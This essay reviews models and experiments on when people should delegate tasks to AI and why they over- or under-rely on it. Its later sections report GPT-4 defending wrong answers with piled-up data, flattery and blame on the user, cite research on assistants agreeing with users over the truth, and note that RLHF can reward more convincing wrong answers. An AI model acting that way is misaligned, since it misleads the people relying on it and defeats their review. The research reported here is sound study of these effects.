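The size of the AI's errors depends on how much the true answers vary between known points. Gans assumes that they follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk in which the difference between two answers has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks. Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but the path is so rough that a small step can still change the answer noticeably. If a task lies at distance u from the known point on its left and v from the one on its right, the expected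 squared error of the AI's guess is

σ² = uv / (u + v).

At a known point, u or v is zero, so the error is zero. In the middle of a gap of length X, both distances are X/2 and the error reaches its maximum, X/4. Since v = X − u, the error can be written as u − u²/X. Over the whole gap, u averages X/2 and u² averages X²/3, so the average error is X/2 − X/3 = X/6. The user sees only the AI's answer and can't tell how far away the known points are.

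### Why a random task tends to fall in a long gap

Gans explains the next step with a bridge made of alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, on which long spans sag and short ones don't. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A walker who considers the bridge safe only when this average is below 6 would wrongly decide to cross if they relied on the engineer's figure. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Similarly, a task picked at random is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one because long gaps contain more tasks.

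For any pattern of gaps, the experienced average is the ordinary average times 1 + CV², where CV (the coefficient of variation) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The spans have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so CV is 0.6 and the formula again gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8.

In his main case, Gans scatters the known points at random (a Poisson process), which makes CV equal to 1. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the gap containing a task averages 2/λ. Dividing 2/λ by 6 gives an average error of 1/(3λ), twice what someone would calculate from the average gap.

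### When to delegate without seeing reliability

How much error a person can accept depends on the work. Gans sets the payoff from using the AI on a task at

1 − σ²/q,

where not using it is worth 0 and a perfect AI answer is worth 1. The tolerance q is the error at which the AI is no better than the alternative. It is large when mistakes are cheap or easy to put right, and small when they are expensive. If the alternative is to do the task unaided, and effort is left out, the tasks with an error above q are the ones outside the frontier.

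Someone who can't see the error on each task has to decide about all of them at once. Replacing σ² with its average, 1/(3λ), gives an average payoff of 1 − 1/(3λq). Gans calls 3λq the reliability ratio, R. It equals the tolerance divided by the average error, so the payoff per task is

1 − 1/R,

and the person should use the AI only if R is at least 1.

If R = 0.75, the average error is a third larger than the person can tolerate, and the payoff is 1 − 1/0.75 = −0.33 per task. Over 100 tasks, she loses 33 times the value of one perfect answer.

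A benchmark could easily hide this loss. If it tests every gap equally, as the engineer does with the spans, it measures half the error that users experience and gives a ratio of 1.5 instead of 0.75. An organization that relies on the benchmark expects to gain 0.33 per task but loses 0.33. With randomly scattered points, the benchmark hides a loss whenever its ratio is at least 1 but below 2.

### What selective delegation is worth

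Now suppose the user can see the error she should expect on each task. She delegates a task when that error is below q and keeps it otherwise. At R = 0.75 she delegates about half of her tasks and gains 0.26 per task on average, counting the tasks she keeps as zero. With the same AI, the user who couldn't see the expected error lost 0.33 per task.

The table gives the results of Gans's formulas at four values of R. The last column is the most a user should pay per task to see the AI's reliability, if the alternative is the better of delegating everything and delegating nothing.

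| R | Payoff from delegating everything | Payoff from delegating selectively | Share of tasks a selective user delegates | Value of seeing reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.26 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 62% | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 78% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 96% | 0.01 |

Knowing where the AI is reliable is most valuable at R = 1, where a user without this knowledge gains nothing from the AI. Gans therefore concludes that human checks are most valuable when a system is almost good enough. His formal condition for mandatory checks is looser, because they only have to be better than delegating everything. At R = 0.75, any check that costs less than 0.60 per task meets this condition. But a check that costs 0.40 leaves the user with 0.26 − 0.40 = −0.14, so she would do better not to use the AI at all.

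Gans also considers a slower reasoning mode that costs extra and reduces the error, most of all on the hardest tasks. Suppose that q is 1, that reasoning costs 0.2 per task, and that it can bring even a very large error down to about 1. The selective user should take the fast answer when its expected error is below about 0.56, use reasoning when it is between 0.56 and 4, and keep the task when it is above 4. Without the reasoning mode, she would keep every task with an expected error above 1. She needs to know the expected error on each task to follow this rule, so reasoning does not replace knowledge of where the AI is reliable.

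### Why workers delegate when the organization loses

So far the person who decides has also received the full payoff. In most jobs, though, the worker puts in the effort and the employer gets much of the benefit from a good result. Gans adds a cost c, the effort it takes the worker to do a task herself. Delegating is worth 1 − 1/R to her and doing the task is worth −c, so she delegates whenever

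1 − 1/R ≥ −c, or equivalently R ≥ 1/(1 + c).

The organization doesn't bear her effort and wants her to delegate only if R is at least 1. At R = 0.75, she delegates if c is at least 1/3. If c is 0.5, each delegated task saves her 0.50 of effort and loses the organization 0.33, so she comes out 0.17 ahead even after counting the organization's loss in full. If c is 0.2, she does the work herself, as the organization wants.

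She can make this choice without any false belief about the AI. She knows R exactly, so training her to judge the system better on average would not change her choice. The model also generously assumes that she cares about the organization's loss as much as her own effort. If she counted only half of the loss, she would delegate at R = 0.75 as soon as c reached 1/6.

Whether this is over-delegation depends on whose effort counts. The worker delegates exactly when the effort saved exceeds the loss from errors. If her employer can use the time she saves, or would otherwise have to pay for it, delegating at c = 0.5 may leave the two of them better off together. It is clearly wasteful only when the saved effort is worth less to the organization than the loss from errors. That could easily be true of a salaried employee who finishes early and has nothing else to do, but it is less likely for someone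 with a long queue of other work.

### Why more knowledge leaves the same unevenness

Gans treats a bigger or better-trained AI as one with a higher λ. Each new point splits a gap into two shorter ones, so no task's expected error rises. Doubling λ halves the average error, from 1/(3λ) to 1/(6λ).

The relative unevenness doesn't change. If the bridge's spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, 80% of the walk is still on the long ones, and the experienced average is still 1.36 times the ordinary average. With randomly scattered points, the CV is 1 at every density, so users still experience twice the error that the average gap suggests.

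However, only errors above a user's tolerance q harm her, and these become rarer as the AI improves. Doubling λ raises R from 0.75 to 1.5, which cuts the share of tasks with such an error from 50% to 22%. Doubling it again cuts the share to 4%. The harm persists only if people respond to a better AI by giving it work where mistakes are more serious, since halving q cancels out a doubling of λ.

Developers can also reduce the unevenness by choosing where to add knowledge. Suppose the bridge has one 2-metre span and one 8-metre span, and an engineer can add a single support. Halving the long span reduces the experienced average from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while halving the short one reduces it only to 6.6. The ordinary average falls to 3.33 metres in both cases. A developer who cares only about a benchmark that measures the ordinary average would therefore have no reason to prefer the support that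 helps users more.

### Why the map of reliability takes so long to learn

In practice, users have to find out where an AI is reliable by trying it. Gans describes a user who has a best guess about the AI's error on every task and a measure of how unsure she is about each guess. She tests the AI, observes its error imperfectly, and revises her guesses about similar tasks. In the most favourable case she always tests the task she is least sure about. Her largest remaining uncertainty after t tests is then, apart from an early phase and a constant, at most

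γ(t)/t,

where γ(t) measures how much t well-chosen tests can reveal about the whole map. If the map is complicated, there is more left to learn after any given number of tests, so γ(t) keeps growing and the bound falls slowly.

Halving the bound takes far more tests when tasks can differ in more ways. Under one standard description of a very rough map, it takes about 4 times as many tests if tasks differ in one respect, 32 times as many if they differ in four, and about 2,000 times as many if they differ in ten. This fits the common experience that people quickly learn what an AI can do with one kind of form but struggle to learn what it can do in general.

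This result puts an upper bound on uncertainty, so it guarantees a minimum speed of learning but doesn't rule out faster learning. Gans calls it "a speed limit on mastery", which is not quite what he proves. A simpler argument from the same paper supports his conclusion better. If a test gives no information about tasks beyond a certain distance, the user has to test every neighbourhood separately. With ten neighbourhoods along each dimension, that means 10 tests in one dimension and 10,000 in four.

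Cautious users may also stop learning. Someone who delegates only where she is confident gets no evidence about other tasks, so she won't notice if a new version becomes good at them. Gans calls this an abstention trap. Improvements close to her usual tasks can still lead her to delegate more gradually over time, but she gets no benefit from distant ones until she deliberately tests them. The result is under-delegation, so the model covers excessive caution as well as carelessness.

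### How well the assumptions hold up

The factor of two comes from assuming that the AI's knowledge is randomly scattered. Evenly spaced points of knowledge would produce no extra exposure, while a few enormous gaps could increase exposure by much more than a factor of two. Gans shows that the effect holds in general, but nobody has measured how much the gaps vary in size for a real language model.

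The assumption that a user's tasks are spread evenly matters even more. If walkers could choose where to walk and spent 80% of the distance on the short spans, their average would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, well below the engineer's 5. Something similar is plausible for language models, because common tasks probably leave more text to train on and people tend to give up on uses that fail. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a version of the paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans (2026) makes the more careful claim that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organization uses AI for most are those it handles worst. A firm can check this from its own records, whereas the doubling depends on a convenient assumption.

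Real tasks also differ in many ways, so a single line can't represent them. In several dimensions, regions around the known points replace the gaps, and a random task is still more likely to fall in a large region. But the simple error formula no longer applies, and Gans acknowledges that the factor of 1 + CV² might not carry over.

The assumption that the AI makes the best possible use of what it knows is harder to defend. GPT-4 had all the interviews for the BCG brand question and still recommended the wrong brand, which doesn't look like a gap in knowledge. In Gans's model, another known point never makes the AI worse at any task, so a user never has to relearn whether to trust it with tasks that used to be safe. The small networks of Tsiokos, who cites the model, also don't fit it well. Extra examples did not reliably fix their errors, and further training could destroy an ability.

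*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* offers a rival explanation: unevenness follows from where training effort goes. It proposes to test whether the early distribution of effort predicts later unevenness better than system size does. If so, there would be little reason to expect relative unevenness to stay constant as systems grow, because developers could increase or reduce it by choosing what to train on.

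Finally, nobody in Gans's main model reviews the AI's answers. With the check he adds later, the worker learns how reliable the AI is on a task, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) makes review a separate choice. In its simulated population, each person repeatedly decides whether to solve a task alone, use the AI's answer, or use it and spend resources to verify it. Collective over-reliance means that people stop verifying the AI's answers and simply use them.

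Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put review into the formula for accuracy. Let h be the worker's chance of being right alone and a the AI's, and let k be the catch rate, which rises with the effort she puts into checking. If she delegates and redoes every task on which she catches an error, her accuracy is

a + (1 − a)kh.

In the illustrative settings, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also counts 30% of her effort against its own payoff. Suppose the effort of doing the task herself lowers her payoff by 3. If she delegates without checking, she loses 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 from lower accuracy and saves 3, a net gain of 1.6. The institution loses 26 × 0.10 = 2.6 and saves 0.9, a net loss of 1.7. She will delegate without checking if she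 is so bad at spotting errors that checking isn't worth her effort.

A better checker with the same costs might choose to put in enough effort to catch 56% of the AI's errors. Her accuracy would then be 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.56 × 0.75, or about 80%, higher than she or the AI achieves alone. The institution would gain about 1.8 per task. Both workers delegate everything to the same AI, and both act rationally. With these numbers, an employer who knew only how well each works without AI could not tell whose delegation would benefit the institution.

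## How effort and checking fall when AI is usually right

Checking the AI's answers takes effort, and most checks find no errors when the AI is nearly always right. A good record therefore gives people a sensible reason to check less. Checking less does the most harm when the next task is outside the frontier but looks like the ones before it.

### What a check is worth

A check pays off only if the AI's answer is wrong, the person notices, and she then gets the task right herself. If a right answer is worth 1, the average value of a check is the second term of the earlier formula for accuracy with checking,

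(1 − a)kh.

Suppose she notices 60% of wrong answers and gets 80% of tasks right alone, so that kh = 0.48, and she counts the effort of a check as a loss of 0.05. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a check is worth 0.12 and she should make it. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a check is worth only 0.024. The benefit equals the effort when the AI is right a little under 90% of the time. The formula ignores right answers she rejects by mistake. Counting them would make checking a good AI even less worthwhile.

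In practice she has to estimate a from the answers she has seen. If she starts with no idea of the AI's accuracy, then after n right answers in a row, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one is wrong is 1/(n + 2). That is one in six after four right answers and one in ten after eight, at which point she should stop checking.

A person who delegates tasks to an AI may have good reason not to check everything, even if she knows that a few tasks are outside the frontier. If the AI always fails on 5 tasks in 100 and never on the rest, she gives up 5 units of value by checking all 100 and recovers only 2.4.

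She makes a mistake when she applies the AI's record to a different kind of task. Eight good market segmentations are some evidence that the ninth will be good, but much weaker evidence that the AI can tell which brand a company should invest in. If the AI always gets the brand question wrong, a check is worth 0.48, nearly ten times its cost, but she skips it because she believes it is worth 0.048. The mistake can also last, because someone who has stopped checking finds few errors, so the AI's record looks better than it is.

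Psychologists studied this problem long before chatbots, under the name automation bias. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites Mosier and Skitka's 1996 work and describes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong advice. Later research found similar errors in medicine, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites two studies of physicians. In a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues, both novice physicians and experienced radiologists made more misdiagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. In a 2023 study, physicians reflected less critically when a system agreed with them.

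### The recruiter experiment

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, makes the stronger claim that a more accurate AI can lead to worse final decisions. In its model, a recruiter sees an AI's score for a candidate and works out the probability that the candidate is good. She can go by the score or spend effort C to find out for certain. She makes the effort only when the probability is between C and 1 − C. With a more accurate AI, the probability falls in that range less often, so she checks less often.

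The table applies his formulas to a case where half the candidates are good and C is 0.1, a tenth of the value of a right decision.

| AI's accuracy alone | Decisions the recruiter leaves to the AI | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 84% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 97% | 0.2% |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, the recruiter makes more wrong decisions because she stops checking cases she would have got right. Her payoff still rises from 0.91 to 0.94 per decision because she saves effort. The employer is worse off, since it gets more wrong decisions and gains nothing from her saved effort. But the model assumes that checking a case always reveals the right answer, and real recruiters can't count on that.

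Dell'Acqua tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelance platform at their usual rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software-engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew which decisions were correct.

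Each recruiter was randomly given no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was almost always right. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Recruiters first did four applications alone and eight with their AI, learning after each whether they had been right. They then did 32 more without feedback. The results cover those 32 applications for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

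| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with the 85% AI, but the one-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Their advantage is clearer on the scale that also counts confidence, but still borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). It is safer to conclude that an AI ten points more accurate did not detectably improve the recruiters' decisions.

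Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer. The weaker AI therefore seems to have made people more careful, though it isn't clear that they opened more of each application. The paper's title suggests instead that the better AI made people less attentive.

Because each decision was yes or no, the average shares of decisions that were correct and that followed the AI can be used to estimate how often recruiters accepted wrong advice. They accepted about half of the 85%-accurate AI's wrong recommendations, but only about one in twenty of the 75%-accurate AI's. They also rejected more of the weaker AI's right recommendations, about 31% compared with 22% for the stronger one. The one-in-twenty figure is sensitive to rounding, but the pattern explains why the extra care improved accuracy so little.

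For the average recruiter this work was inside the frontier, since even the weaker AI was a little more accurate than recruiters alone. Copying the 85% AI every time would have been about ten points more accurate than what the recruiters using it achieved. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI overruled it on 15% of applications, almost always wrongly, although they had been told it was right more than 99% of the time. The experiment therefore shows recruiters relying on AI too little as well as too much, and it doesn't directly measure how an AI's good record affects people using it on a task outside the frontier.

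The weaker AI's advantage came from the 72% of recruiters who described themselves as experienced. Compared with having no AI, the 75% AI raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, and the 85% AI raised it by 1.0. For less experienced recruiters, the gains were 0.4 points with the 75% AI and 2.5 with the 85% AI. These differences are small and imprecise, so they are weak evidence that expertise makes people more vulnerable to a good AI.

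Popular accounts have made the result sound stronger. Recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with none, but Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), says they made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2026 article that Dell'Acqua co-wrote, still lists the study as a working paper. The difference between recruiters with high-quality and low-quality AI was borderline, and it would have to appear again in a larger sample before an employer should choose a worse AI because of it.

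### How the consultants worked with GPT-4

Steven Randazzo and colleagues examined how 244 consultants used GPT-4 to answer the BCG brand question. The two groups that had GPT-4 in the original experiment also totalled 244, so these are almost certainly the same people. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, the researchers recorded and time-stamped the consultants' exchanges with GPT-4 and interviewed the consultants afterwards. They found three ways of working, which differed in who decided what to do and how to do it.

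The team called 14% of the consultants centaurs. They made both decisions themselves and gave GPT-4 narrow tasks. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Another 60% were cyborgs, who set the goal but worked through the task in continuous exchange with GPT-4, often letting it lead. The other 27% were self-automators, who pasted in all the material and took the answer after one or two prompts. Among the self-automators, 44% submitted GPT-4's output unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits.

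Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. This helps show whether the drop in accuracy came from a few heavy delegators or from nearly everyone, which the original results left open. If the centaurs and cyborgs had matched the 84.5% accuracy of the consultants without AI, the self-automators could have brought the average down to 65% by themselves by being right only about 12% of the time. But cyborgs were less accurate than centaurs, so some of the drop may well have come from people who put real effort into working with GPT-4.

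Effort of that kind doesn't necessarily catch more errors. The team's own account in Fortune (2026) describes cyborgs who asked GPT-4 to check its answer and were persuaded when it defended a wrong one. GPT-4 was judging its own work, so rereading the interviews would have been a more independent check, and most consultants had time to do it.

The consultants chose how to work, so these results don't show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. Someone who already knew how to compare brands had less reason to hand the analysis to AI and was more likely to be right anyway. A firm that told everyone to work like a centaur might gain much less than the comparison suggests. To measure the effect, researchers would have to assign the ways of working at random.

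The share of self-automators may also be higher in ordinary offices. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the consultants were unusually diligent and knew that researchers were studying their work.

### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave randomly assigned whether the AI was right. Their January 2026 preprint reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

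Participants with AI could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those with the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8%.

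The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone also got more than half the puzzles wrong, probably often with the same tempting answer. The effect on accuracy is a better measure. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one.

These numbers can be used to test the loss formula r(h − a). When the chatbot had the wrong answer, participants consulted it and adopted that answer on about 42% of puzzles, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.42 × 45.8, or 19 points. The actual loss was 14 points. When the chatbot had the right answer, the predicted gain was 27 points and the actual gain was 25. The loss may have been smaller than predicted because the people who followed wrong advice were less likely than others to solve the puzzles on their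 own. Participants with lower scores on a short intelligence test did follow wrong advice more often.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who had faced more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

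Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But their experiments recorded only people's answers, not how much they scrutinized the AI's. Someone who reasoned carefully, settled on the tempting wrong answer and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered.

The experiments also didn't test the effect of a record of being right, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If such a record affected participants, it was one they had seen in earlier use of similar systems. Participants who said they trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

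One of the other two experiments limited people to 30 seconds per puzzle. This made them less accurate, but they didn't follow wrong answers more often (72%, against 75% without a limit). The other paid participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20% without payment or feedback. The experiment introduced both together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

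Even with payments and feedback, people did worse with a chatbot that gave wrong answers than they did alone. The two incentives together raised accuracy from 42% to 64% without AI, and from 31% to 46% with the wrong chatbot. The drop in accuracy from wrong advice therefore grew from about 12 points to 19, because people who tried harder would have got more answers right on their own.

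## Why plausible errors pass review and attract delegation

A plausible error is a wrong output that looks right to the person reviewing it. She accepts it into her finished work and, because she never finds out, doesn't count it against the AI when she decides what to delegate next. Dell'Acqua and colleagues list such errors among the reasons workers can't easily tell in advance where a language model will help. People who have stopped making an effort miss many errors, but careful reviewers miss plausible ones too.

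### Adding the catch rate to the formula

Suppose the person reviews every answer she takes from the AI and redoes the tasks on which she notices an error. With r as the share of tasks she delegates, adding the catch rate k to the earlier formula for assisted accuracy gives

(1 − r)h + r[a + (1 − a)kh].

In the earlier illustration (h = 0.80, a = 0.50, r = 0.40), the person delegating got 68 of 100 answers right, and 20 of the AI's 40 answers were wrong. If she catches 90% of those 20 errors, she redoes 18 tasks and gets 14.4 of them right, which raises her total to 82.4. If she catches only 10%, she redoes 2 tasks, gets 1.6 right and totals 69.6. She would have got 80 working alone, so the same AI can raise or lower her score depending on how many of its mistakes she notices.

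She breaks even when a delegated task is as likely to end up right as one she does herself, which requires

k = (h − a) / [(1 − a)h].

In the example, the break-even catch rate is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. It doesn't depend on reliance, so delegating less often makes a loss smaller but can't turn it into a gain. The table gives the rate for other values.

| AI's accuracy | Person right 60% of the time alone | Person right 80% | Person right 90% |
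|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 71% | 89% | 95% |
| 50% | 33% | 75% | 89% |
| 70% | Any | 42% | 74% |

Skilled people need to catch a larger share of the AI's errors to match the accuracy they would have without it, because they would get more answers right on their own. If the AI is always wrong, as GPT-4 may have been on the brand question, even a reviewer who catches every error does no better than she would have alone, and she loses the time she spent reviewing.

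The formula makes delegation look better than it is in two ways. First, it ignores false alarms. If she also rejects a fifth of the AI's right answers and redoes those tasks, the break-even point in the example rises from 75% to 80%. Second, it assumes that she does as well on the tasks the AI failed as on any others, although the physicians in the Spanish trial, without seeing the assistant's advice, often made the same mistakes it did. If she would get 60% of the AI's failures right and everything else right, she is still right 80% of the time overall, but she has to catch every AI error to break even.

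### Why over-delegation gathers where errors are plausible

Missed errors also distort what people learn about the AI. Suppose someone delegates spreadsheet formulas and interview summaries to an AI that gets 30% of each wrong. She notices 90% of the bad formulas, because they produce error messages or absurd totals, but only 10% of the bad summaries, because she hasn't reread the interviews. After 100 tasks of each kind, she has seen 27 bad formulas and 3 bad summaries. If she gets 20% of each kind of task wrong herself, she will probably take back the formulas and keep delegating the summaries.

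Both decisions are mistakes if we leave effort aside. She stops delegating the formulas, even though with her corrections they were right 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 92% of the time, compared with 80% when she does them alone. She keeps delegating the summaries, which were right only 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 72% of the time, about 8 percentage points less often than when she writes them herself.

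If she goes on like this, she will delegate both tasks the AI does well and tasks on which she can't see it fail. She can't tell them apart from her own experience, because a task with 3% errors, all of which she notices, looks the same to her as the summaries. She could estimate the true error rate by dividing the error rate she noticed by the share of errors she catches (3% / 0.10 = 30% for the summaries), but she can't learn that share from her own reviews, which leave out the errors she missed. To learn it, she needs someone who knows the right answers to check the work, or she needs to see what happens when people act on it.

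Later consequences can expose errors that she missed in review. If half of the missed errors in the summaries later surface, her count rises to 16.5%, which is still too low to make her stop delegating them. She would take the summaries back only if a little over 60% surfaced. The problem should therefore be mild for code that runs every day and serious for strategic advice, where a client may never learn that another brand would have done better.

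The idea that people over-delegate most on tasks where AI's errors look plausible is an inference. The experiments described earlier support each part of it separately: people change their beliefs about an AI when they see its errors, those beliefs guide what they accept from it, and reviewers pass many wrong answers. But nobody appears to have followed the same people for months while independently checking both the work they kept delegating and the work they took back. The prediction could fail if people mostly delegate whatever bores them, or if their employer decides what they delegate.

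The BCG experiment can't settle this because each consultant faced the brand question only once. But the wrong notes got high coherence scores, which shows that readers get little warning of an error when the prose is good.

### Wrong advice in place of "I don't know"

A reviewer who doubts an answer but doesn't know the right one can say "I don't know". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI system offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. Some could also consult StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions because this model almost always got them wrong.

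In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The live tool had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the team repeated the experiment with stored replies. The gap widened, with people declining 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. In the later experiments, among people who weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%.

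In the last experiment, participants saw the AI's answer automatically, as search engine users now often do. The team also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer. The shares of wrong answers in the table were calculated by subtracting the other two columns from 100%.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
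|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no payment | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, payment | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, payment | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Without payment, the AI's answers raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. Of those, 34 points came from fewer "I don't know" responses and 20 from fewer right answers. Newer language models in the *Nature* study showed much the same change, giving wrong answers where older ones had avoided the question.

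By the calculation used for the BCG results, a fall from 27.5% to 9.2% implies that people adopted the AI's answer 67% of the time, far above the lowest estimates of 16% and 29% for the consultants. One likely reason is that the consultants could check GPT-4's answer against two files. Someone who can't remember the colour of a uniform has nothing to check the answer against, and any colour sounds as plausible as another.

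Paying people for accuracy made them more careful. In an experiment where they could choose whether to consult the AI, they did so on 4.5 of the six questions when they were paid for accuracy and on 5.3 when they weren't. In the last experiment, payment doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's answer and made no difference to those who didn't. But under the payment rule, the average person would have lost about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and 39 cents with it. None of the three experiments that tested it confirmed Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available.

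One experiment also asked people how confident they were. Without payment, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for those with it. Asking about confidence may have encouraged people to guess, since even those without AI declined to answer only 17% of the time in this experiment.

It may have been reasonable for participants to trust a chatbot about a film, because chatbots answer many factual questions correctly and the participants didn't know that these questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, people's behaviour can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The participants' confidence in answers they couldn't check is harder to defend.

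The results also provide little evidence of how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. When the team tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. With those models, access to AI might well have raised accuracy. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when IBM Think interviewed Capraro about it.

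### Asking the AI to defend its answer

A user who doubts an AI's answer can ask it to justify that answer. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied BCG consultants who did this on the brand question. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's recommendation by asking for explanations or pushing back, and the replies tended to escalate in three steps. GPT-4 first added statistics and other information to support its conclusion. When a consultant pressed further, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. If the consultant still objected, GPT-4 used a wider range of arguments and did more to build rapport.

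The team sorted these replies into appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. A reply might appeal to credibility by presenting an error as minor, setting out a calculation in great detail or blaming the user for not supplying the financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 produced large volumes of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm a consultant and lead her to override her own judgement. Consultants would then catch fewer errors, because they would have more figures to check and the clue they need is in the interviews.

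Accounts of the study give different sizes. Stackpole reports 244 consultants, the same number who had GPT-4 for the brand question, so the 72 are probably those among them who challenged it. Walsh also reports 4,339 prompts. That figure more likely covers all 244 consultants, at about 18 prompts each, because 72 people with about half an hour each would have had to write a prompt every 30 seconds. If so, fewer than a third of the consultants seriously questioned the answer.

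Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the study used GPT-4, a 2023 model. He also objects that the case may not have a correct answer, which would mean GPT-4 was only defending a position, as a business student might. The first objection is fair, since newer models may respond differently. The second is less convincing, because 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the answer the case's designers intended.

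A bigger problem is that the study describes GPT-4's replies without isolating their effect. The consultants chose whether to challenge GPT-4, and those who did may have differed from the rest in skill or in how they worked. "Persuasion" may also be the wrong word for giving more reasons when asked for them, since a model with the right answer should do the same.

A model's defence of its answer helps the user judge that answer only if the model responds differently when it is right. Suppose she thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model would defend 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, hearing a defence should raise her estimate to 75%. If it would defend 90% of both, her estimate should stay at 50%. The study covers only the brand question, so it includes no comparison with a case that GPT-4 gets right.

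In *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, Ferrazzi and Smith describe the study as a Harvard Business School working paper. A model that gave way whenever someone objected would be no more useful as a check than one that defends its mistakes. Ferrazzi and Smith also cite research by Anthropic in which leading AI assistants sometimes agreed with the user instead of telling the truth.

### Training that rewards what looks right

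Developers may also unintentionally make errors more plausible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so a model can improve its score by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

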